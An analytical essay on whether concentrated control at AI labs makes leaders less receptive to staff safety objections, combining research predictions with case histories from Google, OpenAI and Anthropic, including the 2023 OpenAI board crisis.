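Hindsight adds to the bias. An investigator who knows how a plane crashed will search the files for someone who predicted it, and a company with tens of thousands of engineers and mechanics probably employed one. The manager who received that warning may have received many others that week, most of them about things that never went wrong. To find out how well leaders tell good warnings from bad ones, researchers would need a company's full record of safety concerns, including false alarms and problems that managers quietly fixed.

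## What the research predicts for AI labs

Nobody outside the AI labs has a full record of the safety concerns their staff raise, and it is easy to fit the few disputes that reach the press to almost any theory about the people in charge. It helps to settle beforehand what the research on power leads us to expect, and what would count against it. The research suggests five predictions:

1. As a leader's control over a lab grows, that leader acts on a smaller share of safety objections.
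2. Among labs under equal competitive pressure, those with more concentrated control act on a smaller share.
3. Powerful leaders discount objections from experts as heavily as objections from people with no special knowledge.
4. Leaders who answer to a body that can remove them act on a larger share.
5. Staff keep some objections to themselves because they expect no hearing.

Shares matter here rather than totals, because a company that grows from 200 employees to 5,000 will probably reject more objections whoever runs it.

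### How strong the support is

The main reason to expect leaders to listen less as their control grows is that volunteers in priming experiments used less advice after researchers made them feel powerful. Those experiments can show cause and effect, but they lasted minutes, and nobody seems to have tracked how chief executives' use of advice changed as they gained votes or lost board seats. The evidence is fair for the direction of the change and poor for its size. The prediction is wrong if leaders act on the same share of objections, or a larger one, after gaining control. The prediction also implies that a founder who gives up voting control should start acting on a larger share of objections.

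Kim and May report a partly contrary result. They asked 202 people to imagine buying photo software and rate how likely they would be to consult other customers' reviews, and how useful and relevant the reviews would be. People who felt they had power over others were slightly less interested in the reviews (coefficient −0.12), while people who felt able to resist influence were slightly more interested (0.13). A founder nobody can remove might therefore be more willing to ask for advice. But reading reviews doesn't threaten anyone's plans, as a safety objection can, and people who ask for advice don't always follow it.

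Support for the comparison between labs is weaker. See and colleagues found only a slight link between power and advice-taking at work, among people whose average age was 28, and De Wit and colleagues found no overall link among supervisors. Adams and colleagues' work on share returns suggests that labs with powerful leaders might instead go to extremes, some acting on nearly every objection and others on almost none. On average, they might act on objections no less often than other labs.

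There are also very few labs to compare. Suppose someone ranks five labs by how concentrated their control is, and again by how few objections they act on. If control made no difference, the two rankings would still match perfectly by chance 1 time in 120, and would differ only by one swapped pair of adjacent labs 4 times in 120. A looser match would be weak evidence. Even a perfect match could be explained by some other difference between the labs.

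The prediction about experts rests mainly on two experiments with students by Tost and colleagues. As a baseline, Bailey and colleagues found that people in general gave more weight to advice when the adviser's description suggested it would be good. A leader who fits the prediction would give a security engineer's warning about security little or no more weight than a salesperson's.

Tost and colleagues gave their volunteers unsolicited advice, and they cite research suggesting that people guard their independence more closely when they haven't asked for advice. Leaders are therefore likely to discount experts more when employees object without being asked than when the lab has hired outside testers to look for problems.

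Both experiments come from one paper. Many Co-Authors lists Francesca Gino as involved in collecting the data for all four studies in that paper and all three in the 2013 paper on domineering leaders. Harvard faulted neither paper, but the prediction about experts should count as tentative until a team without her repeats the work.

None of the main experiments tested whether leaders listen more when someone can remove them. The closest was De Wit and colleagues' experiment, in which managers took more advice if they had recalled power as a responsibility rather than an opportunity. But that experiment reminded managers of their duties, and a threat of dismissal might instead make them take less advice. Managers who worry about losing power may resist decision aids and group decisions, according to evidence cited by See and colleagues, and Fast and colleagues found that managers who doubted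 their own competence were less open to employees' ideas.

The effect also depends on what the board wants, because a board that wants an early launch gives its chief executive another reason to refuse a delay. Anyone testing this prediction has to establish the board's wishes first. Otherwise, they can explain away every failure by supposing that the board wanted speed. The prediction overlaps with the comparison between labs, since control is concentrated only if nobody can easily remove the leader. The more specific prediction here is that the power to remove a leader matters even if the board never overrules a decision.

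The prediction about silence has the best support from real workplaces, which comes from Morrison and See's work on employees who feel powerless and Beri and Baker's sample of whistleblowers. Outsiders can't count objections that nobody raised, but they can look for signs of them. If a lab opens an anonymous channel that staff trust and they raise few new objections through it, they probably weren't withholding many.

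When staff stay silent, the other predictions can also look wrong even if they are right. Suppose staff have 100 concerns and the leader would act on 20 of them (the numbers are invented). If staff raise all 100, the leader acts on 20%. If they learn which concerns are hopeless and stop raising 60 of those, the leader acts on 20 out of 40, or 50%, and so looks more receptive without having changed.

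### What a tendency means for one leader

Suppose the correlation between power and advice-taking among leaders is −0.20. This number is also invented, but it lies between the −0.09 in See and colleagues' workplace survey and the −0.33 in their study of undergraduates. If we split the leaders into a more powerful half and a less powerful half, we can compare the share of each half that takes more advice than the median leader. With no correlation, both shares would be 50%.

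A common rule of thumb is to move each figure from 50% by half the correlation, here ten percentage points, which gives 40% in the high-power half and 60% in the low-power half. This rule treats power and advice-taking as either high or low. If both follow a bell curve instead, the figures are closer to 44% and 56%.

Even by the higher estimates, 40 out of every 100 powerful leaders take more advice than the median, so assuming that a particular powerful leader takes less would be right 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A tendency of that size might matter to a government writing rules for hundreds of companies, but it is too small to support a conclusion about one chief executive. The heads of AI labs also probably hold far more power than anyone in See and colleagues' studies did, and the effect could be larger or smaller for them.

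### Other explanations for the same disputes

At least five other explanations could account for a leader who rejects objections or a company that dismisses the people who raise them.

| Explanation | What we should see if it is right |
|---|---|
| Commercial competition | Leaders refuse objections that would cost time or money and accept cheap ones. Refusals rise when a rival is about to launch, whoever controls the lab. |
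| Mistaken objections | Leaders refuse weak objections and accept strong ones. Independent experts who see the evidence mostly agree with the company. |
| Real breaches of confidentiality | The company punishes leaks unrelated to safety just as severely. Objectors who kept its secrets keep their jobs. |
| Stubborn people become leaders | A leader refuses about the same share before and after gaining control, and resists advice on other subjects too. |
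| Middle managers filter bad news | The leader acts on most of the objections that arrive. Internal records show that others stopped lower down. |

Researchers can separate the effect of power from a leader's stubbornness by following one leader as that leader's control changes, but not by comparing labs. Boards may even favour stubborn candidates unintentionally if people who reject advice seem more competent, as *Individuals Adjust Their Degree of Advice Taking to Impress Others* proposes.

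The other explanations can be true alongside the power explanation. Managers may filter bad news because they fear a boss whom nobody can overrule, in which case power is the underlying cause. An employee may break a confidentiality rule only after the leader has ignored several private warnings. A leader who rejects every objection will be right about all the mistaken ones, so a record of correct rejections is reassuring only if the leader also accepted the sound objections.

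Competition is the hardest factor to separate from power because all the frontier labs compete with one another. It might reverse the expected effect of control. A founder with a majority of the votes can delay a launch against investors' wishes, while a chief executive who could lose the job over a bad quarter may not. If costly objections succeed more often at labs with a dominant founder, the comparison between labs will have failed.

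### How little one dismissal proves

Suppose an employee keeps pressing a safety objection. To use invented numbers, the company has a 0.70 probability of dismissing the employee if the power explanation is right, and 0.65 if commercial pressure is the explanation. A dismissal then favours the power explanation by 0.70/0.65, or about 1.08 to 1. Someone who had thought the two explanations equally likely should raise the probability of the power explanation from 50% to about 52%.

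Ten independent dismissals would favour the power explanation by (0.70/0.65)¹⁰, or about 2.1 to 1, raising its probability to about 68%. If a company dismisses three people on the same day over the same dispute, those dismissals are not independent and should count as closer to one case than to three.

Cases in which objectors keep their jobs are also evidence. The probability of keeping the job is 0.30 under the power explanation and 0.35 under commercial pressure, so each such case favours commercial pressure by about 1.17 to 1 and offsets roughly two dismissals. If seven out of ten objectors lost their jobs, exactly the rate the power explanation predicts, the ten cases together would favour power by only 1.06 to 1. Reporters are much more likely to hear about the seven than the three, and anyone who counted only the seven would overstate the case for power.

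One well-chosen case can be stronger evidence than ten dismissals. Suppose staff ask for a change that would cost almost nothing and delay nothing. Commercial pressure gives a leader little reason to refuse, so the probability of refusal might be 0.10 under that explanation and 0.50 under the power explanation. A single refusal would then favour power by 5 to 1. These numbers are invented too, but they show why it is worth looking for disputes in which the explanations predict very different responses.

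### Six questions for every dispute

A dramatic story can easily leave out the details that distinguish these explanations. Asking the same six questions about every dispute, including those that ended well, helps researchers avoid noticing only the facts that fit one theory.

1. **Who held control?** This means the votes, the board seats and the power to remove the chief executive at the time of the dispute, since all of these can change within a year.
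2. **What did staff object to?** It matters how easily anyone can check the objection, and how much time or money it would have cost the lab to agree.
3. **Did the leader hear the objection?** A dated message to the chief executive is good evidence. A complaint to a line manager shows only that the line manager heard it.
4. **Did a decision change?** The best comparison is with a plan that the company had recorded before anyone objected.
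5. **What happened to the objector?** Pay, duties and access to information matter as well as the job itself, and so does the treatment of other employees who broke the same rule.
6. **What does the company say?** Its account may include facts that the objector left out, and a specific reason is easier to check than a general one.

Outsiders almost never see whether a leader weighed an objection, so none of the questions covers this directly. The nearest substitute is a company's written reply to the substance of the argument. If the public record doesn't answer a question, the answer should be left blank, because the leader may have ignored the objection or the company may have replied confidentially.

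## Who controls the labs, and their first safety disputes, 2018–2022

The easiest of the six questions to answer is usually who held control, because companies that sell shares have to tell investors who elects their directors. The directors can dismiss the chief executive, but a chief executive with a majority of the votes, as Holmes had at Theranos, can replace any directors who try.

### Control in December 2026

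The table runs roughly from the lab whose leader is easiest to remove on paper to the one whose leader is hardest to remove.

| Lab | Who elects the board | Who could remove the leader | What changed in 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director | The company's board, whose members the Foundation can replace | Restructured under the Foundation in October 2025; filed confidentially for a stock listing in June 2026 |
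| Anthropic | A trust elects four of seven directors; the founders hold most of the votes for the other three | A majority of the board | Trust gained the right to a fourth director; founders gained 50.1% of the general vote; shares listed in November 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold just over half the votes at its owner, Alphabet | Alphabet's management, which can replace the head of the lab | Page and Brin kept their majority |
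| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg holds about 60% of the votes | The board on paper, but Zuckerberg can replace its members | Zuckerberg kept his majority |
| xAI | Elon Musk holds over 82% of the votes at its owner, SpaceX | The board on paper, but Musk can outvote all other shareholders | SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 and listed its shares in June |

OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) gives the Foundation's board the sole power to appoint the company's directors, as long as the Foundation keeps a special class of stock. The Foundation can also remove directors, but campaigners point out in Not For Private Gain's *November update* that this right is not exclusive. The company is now a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as profit. OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* calls the result the "strongest representation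 of mission-focused governance in the industry today".

That depends on whether the Foundation's directors would ever overrule the company's. According to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, the two boards were almost identical at the time of the restructuring, and the Foundation's directors largely deferred to the chief executive, Sam Altman. But the Foundation's safety committee can stop a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it, so a researcher whose objection Altman rejects could in principle still win there. Outsiders can't yet judge how well this works, and as of Not For Private Gain's *Sept 2026 update* (2026), OpenAI had not yet published its first report under the new arrangements.

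Anthropic has divided control between a trust and its founders. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public, describes the trust as financially disinterested trustees who can elect and remove a majority of the directors. The seven founders jointly hold one special share, which carries 50.1% of the general vote and no claim on profits. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains that they keep that vote even if they give away nearly all their other stock. If most of the founders can't agree, the special share's votes are split in the same proportion as the public's. The share lapses if fewer than three founders remain in the group for 90 days.

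The founders therefore can't choose a majority of the board, and the trust's four directors could dismiss Dario Amodei, the chief executive, against the founders' wishes. But all four would have to agree, and the trust has to fill the seats first. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that one seat was vacant in October 2026, shortly before the listing. That left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders, the latter including Amodei and his sister Daniela. The charter at the time also let the chief executive break ties.

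The trust acquired its board majority in stages. It was originally to elect one of five directors and eventually three (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). Since February 2026 it has had the right to elect four of seven (Zinner, *Anthropic After the IPO*, 2026). The trustees choose their own successors. In October they were the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former Federal Reserve chairman and a physicist. Mowshowitz thinks they look like a body for good governance rather than AI safety (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026).

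Mowshowitz also concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees have their own class of stock, which carries votes on only a few matters. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described these in advance as tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues. If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic's staff have a formal say that employees of the other labs lack, but they can overrule the trust only by voting with the founders.

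Control is simpler at the other three companies. Alphabet's and Meta's founders own shares that carry ten votes each, so they can sell a lot of stock without losing their majorities. Musk has more formal power than any of those founders. He was to be SpaceX's chief executive, chief technology officer and chairman when it went public, according to AFP's *All in on Musk, SpaceX's self-declared 'dream weaver'* (2026).

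Google DeepMind is hard to compare with the other labs because its head is an employee of a much larger company. It could count as founder-controlled because of Page and Brin's votes, or as a lab whose leader is easy to remove because Alphabet can replace its head at any time. That choice could change the result of a comparison between labs.

### Limits outside the charter

Even a chief executive with most of the votes needs researchers, money and computers.

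Researchers may be the hardest to replace, and rivals are eager to hire them. This gives them leverage, but it doesn't always restrain a leader. In November 2023, OpenAI's staff helped Altman get his job back by threatening to leave.

Investors who can't win a vote can still decline to buy more shares. Anthropic warned buyers of its ordinary shares that they generally wouldn't be able to affect the outcome of any vote, and still completed the sale on 20 November (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI also badly needs outside money. An analyst quoted in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (O'Brien, 2026) said it had few other places to find the enormous sums it needs. OpenAI was in no hurry to list because it wanted to do some things it thought would be easier as a private company.

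Suppliers of computing power may have the strongest hold over the labs. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026) report in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* that Anthropic disclosed $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure in its October filing. Zinner puts the company's total commitments at roughly $900 billion over many years, with $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September 2026. Mowshowitz gives its third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion. At that rate, annual revenue would be $67.2 billion, slightly less than the commitments due in those twelve months.

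Delaying a major model would therefore be expensive, but Anthropic could afford it. The company expected to keep about $117 billion from its share sales, enough to pay the year's commitments even with no revenue. A lab with less cash would find it harder to agree if its staff asked for the same delay.

Some suppliers are also owners or competitors. Google sells Anthropic computing capacity, competes with it and owns 13.4% of its stock. Google's shares carry no general voting rights, but as of November it still had up to $10 billion in financing to provide, subject to conditions. Zinner notes that these contractual rights are not evidence that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

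Most of these pressures favour faster releases, since suppliers want to be paid and investors want growth. Only the researchers are likely to threaten trouble over an unsafe launch, and they don't all agree about which launches are unsafe.

### Achiam and Musk, 2018

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million in its early years. In February 2018 he spoke to 50 or 60 OpenAI employees about his decision to leave its board. He said he was leaving because of a conflict with Tesla, his car company, which was also developing AI (Legum, 2026, *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk*).

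Joshua Achiam, a 25-year-old who had joined as an intern the year before, interrupted Musk. Achiam thought Musk was describing a race to build artificial general intelligence (AI with the full range of human abilities), and that his plan to pursue it at Tesla was unsafe and reckless. Achiam testified about the exchange in May 2026 as a witness in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. "He snapped and called me a jackass," he said, as quoted in *那个当面把马斯克怼到破防的刺头，也离开 OpenAI 了* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿.

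Musk heard this objection but, by Achiam's account, did not answer it. Musk's lawyer suggested that Musk might have been trying to push Achiam out of his comfort zone. Achiam rejected that and thought Musk was simply upset at being challenged. There is no sign that Musk changed his plans, and he founded xAI five years later.

Musk had limited power over Achiam, though. He ran Tesla, but he was giving up his formal role at OpenAI, where Achiam worked. Achiam kept his job and stayed at OpenAI until 2026. Dario Amodei and another colleague gave him a small golden statue of the back half of a donkey, inscribed with the message never to stop being a jackass for safety.

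The story is weak evidence that powerful people resent criticism, because many people without power would snap at someone who interrupted their farewell speech. Achiam was also recalling it eight years later, while working for the company Musk was suing. The trial did little to test his account, because the judge dismissed Musk's case after the jury found that Musk had sued too late.

### Project Maven, 2018

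A month after that exchange, news broke that Google was helping the Pentagon with Project Maven, a programme that used AI to identify objects in drone video. More than 3,000 employees signed a letter to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive. They argued that "Google should not be in the business of war" and asked him to cancel the contract and promise never to build technology for warfare. The number of signatures later passed 4,000, and about a dozen employees resigned.

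Google said the software flagged images for people to review and was for non-offensive uses only. In June the head of its cloud business, Diane Greene, told staff that Google would not renew the contract when it ran out in 2019. A week later Pichai published AI principles that ruled out weapons but allowed other military work.

The signatories feared that their work would help to kill people, so theirs was a safety objection in a broad sense. It was as much moral as technical. Staff didn't claim that the software would malfunction, and a technical test couldn't have settled the matter.

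Page and Brin held a majority of Alphabet's votes throughout, so nobody could have forced the company to give way, but its managers did. Their decision was a real change, because leaked emails showed that Google's sales staff had hoped the contract would lead to much larger ones. Still, Google gave up fairly little. It finished the contracted work, the contract was tiny beside its advertising revenue, and losing engineers would have hurt more. Google dropped the pledge about weapons from its principles in 2025, less than seven years after making it.

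Google does not appear to have dismissed anyone for signing the letter. Meredith Whittaker, who had helped organise the campaign, said in 2019 that the company was retaliating against her for her activism, which by then also included a staff walkout over sexual harassment. Google denied this, and outsiders can't tell whether her opposition to Maven affected how the company treated her.

### Timnit Gebru's departure from Google, 2020

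Timnit Gebru co-led a Google team that studied the ethics of AI. In 2020 she and several colleagues and outside academics wrote a paper on the dangers of large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. They warned about the energy the models used, the prejudices they absorbed from text on the internet, and how easily people could mistake fluent writing for understanding. Google's managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the Google employees' names from it.

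Both sides agree on much of what followed. Gebru asked who had reviewed the paper and what they had objected to. She wrote that if Google didn't meet her conditions, she would arrange a date to leave. She also emailed a group of colleagues, criticising the company's treatment of women and minorities. She told them to stop writing documents about diversity because the documents made no difference. On 2 December, while she was on holiday, a manager replied that Google would not meet her conditions and accepted her resignation. The manager cited her email to colleagues as the reason she had to leave immediately.

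Gebru says that Google fired her, and that she had offered to discuss a leaving date but had not resigned. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, said that she had set an ultimatum and the company had respected her decision to leave. He also said that her team had submitted the paper for review a day before its deadline, though Google required two weeks, and that the paper overlooked recent research on making models more efficient and less biased.

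Dean's criticisms were specific enough for others to check. Other researchers said that Google often let late papers through, which weakens his complaint about the deadline. Nicolas Le Roux, who worked there, wrote that reviewers had always checked his own papers for sensitive information and never for how well they covered earlier research. If that was typical, Google held Gebru to a stricter standard than her colleagues. Managers may have done so because they disliked her conclusions, but equally because the paper was about a technology central to Google's business or because they were already in conflict with her.

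The managers who made the decision had clearly heard the objection, but it is not publicly known whether Pichai had heard it before Gebru left. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a protest, and Pichai apologised for the doubts her departure had raised and promised a review. Google later changed how it reviewed research and handled some employees' departures, but did not bring Gebru back. In February 2021 it fired Margaret Mitchell, who had led the team with Gebru and had been searching her own emails for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. Google said Mitchell had broken its rules by moving confidential files out of the company.

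### The founding of Anthropic, 2020–2021

In December 2020, OpenAI announced that Dario Amodei, its vice president of research, was leaving. Several colleagues left with him. In 2021, seven former OpenAI employees, including Amodei and his sister Daniela, founded Anthropic.

Dario Amodei and the colleagues who left OpenAI with him have described the disagreement only in general terms. Amodei has said in interviews that his group believed that making models larger would make them far more capable, and that developers needed to work on safety at the same time. Press reports attributed the departures to OpenAI's 2019 deal with Microsoft and its decision to sell access to its models. Amodei told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that this was wrong, and that it was unproductive to argue with someone else's vision when he could pursue his own. When the group left, OpenAI said that it supported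 the move and that the new project would probably focus more on research than on products.

A nonprofit board controlled OpenAI then, as one does now, and it could have dismissed Altman. Amodei was senior enough to put his case to Altman directly, so Altman must have heard at least some of it. We don't know which decisions the group asked him to change, so we can't say whether he refused any of their requests. OpenAI did, however, go on selling access to its models. Nobody seems to have punished the group for objecting, though some members may have felt they could no longer do their work there.

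The founders designed their company to limit its directors. Anthropic argues in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that being a public benefit corporation allows directors to consider the public interest but doesn't make them answer to the public. The trust was meant to add that accountability. By late 2026 the seven founders had also given themselves a majority of the general vote. They once left a lab over safety, but that doesn't guarantee they will listen to their own staff. If the research on power is right, each increase in their control makes them a little less likely to do so.

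### The same votes and different outcomes

The two disputes at Google make the most useful comparison because Page and Brin held a majority of the votes during both, so their control can't explain why the staff who objected to Maven won and Gebru lost. Maven is also some evidence against the prediction that companies with concentrated control act on fewer objections, since a mass protest succeeded even though the founders could have overruled everyone. But it is a single case, and hired managers made the decision. The outcome might have been different if Page or Brin had cared personally about the contract.

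What Google stood to lose explains the difference better. Giving up Maven meant losing a small contract, while Gebru's paper raised doubts about a technology that Google was building into its main products. The timing also differed. Thousands of employees objected to Maven while Google could still change course, but most of those who protested for Gebru did so after she had gone, when giving in would have meant publicly reversing her managers' decision.

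Gebru was also an expert on the subject, while most of the Maven signatories were not experts on drone warfare. Her defeat fits the prediction that powerful people discount expertise, but it fits equally well with the explanation that the number of objectors matters more than their expertise. A company can replace one researcher more easily than thousands of engineers, even if the researcher is right.

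The people at OpenAI who disagreed with Altman were few but hard to replace. They got what they wanted by leaving to form their own lab, which became a serious competitor to OpenAI. Their departure also meant that OpenAI lost several of the people most likely to raise the next objection.

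## OpenAI's board crisis and the resignations that followed, 2023–2024

Three years after Amodei's group left OpenAI, Altman faced opposition from directors who had the power to dismiss him, and they did so on 17 November 2023. Within five days he was back as chief executive, and three of the four directors who had voted against him were leaving the board.

### A memo hidden from the chief executive

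On paper the directors were powerful, because they ran the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI and could dismiss the chief executive without asking investors. Altman sat on the board with co-founders Greg Brockman, who chaired it, and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The three independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, head of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. These three owned no shares in OpenAI, so they had no financial stake in a fast launch.

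Sutskever and the independent directors voted 4–0 to dismiss Altman, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026). In its announcement, OpenAI (2023) said that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had made it harder for the directors to do their job. The announcement gave no examples. The board also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned the same day.

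Much of the story behind that announcement came out through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Sutskever testified in October 2025, and the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* (2025) records part of his testimony. At the independent directors' request, he had written them a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He thought Altman should be dismissed. He sent the memo by disappearing email and did not show it to Altman because he feared Altman "would just find a way to make [the discussions with the directors] disappear".

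Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. He waited because removing him did not seem feasible until several directors had left and most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". A chief scientist with a board seat is about as powerful as an employee can be, so his long silence is good evidence for the prediction that staff withhold objections when they don't expect to be heard. But Sutskever did not show Altman the memo, so nobody can know how Altman would have answered it.

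Most or all of the memo's screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and Sutskever did not check her accounts with the other people involved. In one section, he wrote that Altman had lied to Murati about a colleague's opinion on whether GPT-4 Turbo, a model released that November, had to go before the company's deployment safety board. Sutskever had not asked the colleague, and in the deposition he said he did not know whether the model had gone through the review. In another section, he accused Altman of "subtle retaliation" after Murati gave Altman critical feedback, but he had not spoken to the other person who attended their meetings. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

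His testimony still deserves some weight because he had reasons to go easy on Altman. When he testified, he had a financial interest in OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his lawyers. Murati testified separately that Altman had at times deceived her and others, and that he told different people opposite things (Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026)).

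### How far the dispute was about safety

Few of the complaints were strictly safety objections, because the directors did not dismiss Altman over a particular model they thought dangerous. Toner testified that the trouble was a pattern of behaviour "related to his honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). Sutskever did connect this behaviour to safety in his memo, writing that Altman had created an environment "not conducive to the development of safe artificial general intelligence".

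McCauley testified that the nonprofit's structure worked only if managers kept the board informed, and that the directors doubted they could trust what Altman told them (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). If directors cannot rely on the chief executive's account of a safety review, they have no easy way to find out whether it took place. Adams and colleagues had suggested that ordinary companies have the same weakness. Shivon Zilis, an earlier director who now works for Musk, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" over the company's release of ChatGPT in 2022 without informing it.

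One dispute shortly before Altman's dismissal was plainly about safety. In October 2023 Toner and two colleagues published a paper criticising how OpenAI had released ChatGPT and praising Anthropic for holding back its own chatbot. The New York Times reported that Altman reprimanded her and told colleagues the paper could harm OpenAI while a federal regulator was investigating the company. Sutskever said in his deposition that he and Altman had discussed whether to ask Toner to leave the board.

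A chief executive who tries to remove a director for criticising the company's safety record is punishing an objector, but Altman's reaction to the article may have had little to do with safety. Directors don't usually praise a competitor in print. Sutskever, who was no ally of Altman's by then, also thought the article "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director, and at one point he supported her removal. Removing her would still have left OpenAI without one of the few people entitled to overrule Altman.

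### Five days in November

The board made Murati interim chief executive and expected the company to carry on. Sutskever had thought the staff would not "feel strongly either way", but senior executives told the directors that OpenAI would collapse unless Altman returned, and that its collapse would defeat its mission. According to Sutskever, Toner replied that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with the mission. Over the weekend the directors also discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken charge. Sutskever opposed the idea and the other directors were more favourable, but the talks soon ended because of practical obstacles that Anthropic had raised.

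By Sunday night the directors had failed to agree on terms with Altman and had chosen another interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, a former head of the video site Twitch. Microsoft had put $13 billion into OpenAI and supplied its computers, but had no seat on its board and no advance warning of the dismissal. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, then announced that he was hiring Altman and Brockman. He testified that he wanted to stop them from starting a new company or joining a rival, saying "We wanted to hang on to the band," according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*.

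Microsoft also offered jobs to the rest of OpenAI's staff, which made a mass resignation a credible threat. On Monday employees began signing a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. More than 700 of about 770 eventually signed, including Sutskever, who said publicly that he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2023, *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman*). He later said at the trial that he had backed Altman's return to keep OpenAI from being destroyed. Late on Tuesday the two sides announced a deal.

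Altman disputes the board's account of why it dismissed him. He testified in May 2026 that there had been "misunderstandings and a breakdown of trust" but that he was "not trying to deceive the board" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Asked about the charge that he had not been candid, he said he doubted it was the full reason, and added that the directors had asked him the next morning to come back, according to the Daily Journal. Such an offer would suggest that the directors were less sure of their case than their announcement implied, though it could also mean they had realised overnight how much they stood to lose.

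### The new board and the outside review

Altman helped choose the people who would oversee him. He testified that he would return only if the old directors left and were replaced by a "stable" board that "would work with me", The Mendocino Voice reports. GeekWire's *‘Strong, strong no’* describes text messages, shown at the trial, in which he discussed candidates with Nadella and two other Microsoft executives on 21 November. Nadella objected to two candidates because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. Altman then proposed a board of D'Angelo, the technology executive Bret Taylor and the former US treasury secretary Larry Summers, and asked whether the Microsoft executives could accept it.

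Musk's lawyer asked Nadella why none of the people he had suggested for the board came from a safety background. Nadella replied that he had not thought safety was the problem and that the board needed "the right sort of maturity". He also testified that Altman had started the discussion and that the board could have ignored his suggestions.

Altman didn't get everything he wanted. D'Angelo, who had voted to dismiss him, stayed on the board, while Altman temporarily lost his own seat and accepted an outside investigation. But Altman could now veto his supervisors, a power that no charter gave him.

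The law firm WilmerHale investigated Altman's dismissal for a committee of the new board, interviewing dozens of people and reviewing more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published only a summary of the firm's report, as OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024) noted. According to the summary, the dismissal came from a loss of trust and not from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances. The summary also stated that the old directors had been free to dismiss Altman, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal" and that they had acted hastily, without a full inquiry and without giving him a chance to respond.

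WilmerHale concluded that the directors' announcement had correctly stated their reasons, but it left open whether they were right that Altman had misled them. Some readers still took the summary as a finding that Altman had been honest. The review was much broader than the one Enron commissioned after Watkins's warning, but in both cases the people who hired the lawyers had a stake in the answer. A finding against Altman would have forced the new directors to reopen a crisis they had joined the board to end. Sutskever said he knew of no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor or Summers, though he was too far removed to judge the investigation itself.

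In March 2024 the board gave Altman back his seat and added three directors, whose backgrounds were mainly in health, entertainment and retail technology. It also set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline. Rosie Campbell, who worked on one of OpenAI's safety teams, testified that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the old ones. OpenAI later appointed Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, to the board, and he chairs its safety committee.

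### Why the board lost

The directors had less power than their legal rights suggested. They could appoint and fire the chief executive, but OpenAI's value lay mostly in the people who built its models. Those people could move to Microsoft, which already had a licence to use OpenAI's technology, and the directors had nothing comparable to offer them. Altman was hard to remove, even without the special shares that protect some founders, because too many other people would have left with him.

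Nearly all of OpenAI's employees took Altman's side, which complicates any account of him as a powerful man who ignored his employees. But their signatures don't show that all 700 thought he was honest or careful about safety. Murati thought him deceptive and still wanted him to remain chief executive, because OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". Sutskever had written the case against him and signed anyway. The directors had told the staff almost nothing about their reasons for firing him. Many employees also expected to sell shares soon in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, which might have fallen through if the company broke up. Once most of their colleagues had threatened to leave, even employees with doubts about Altman had good reason to sign, since the company would be worth little without its staff.

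The crisis also weakens an assumption behind the prediction that leaders listen more when a body can remove them. OpenAI's board had that power over Altman throughout 2023, yet the directors complained that he resisted their oversight. He may have doubted that they would dismiss him, or expected to get his job back if they did. Testing the prediction therefore requires asking whether a dismissal would last, as well as whether the charter permits it.

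### Leopold Aschenbrenner's security memo

Leopold Aschenbrenner joined OpenAI in 2023 to work on superalignment, the company's name for research on keeping control of AI systems much more intelligent than people. That year he wrote a memo arguing that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its models or research. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in June 2024 that he first showed the memo to colleagues and a few senior managers, then sent it to some board members after what he called a major security incident.

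Aschenbrenner says that the directors pressed managers about security, that managers were very unhappy with him for going to the board, and that human resources gave him an official warning for it. OpenAI fired him in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He had shared a document about preparing for advanced AI with three outside researchers. He says that this was normal practice and that he had removed anything sensitive. By his account, the company told him that the security memo was the reason it fired him rather than giving him another warning.

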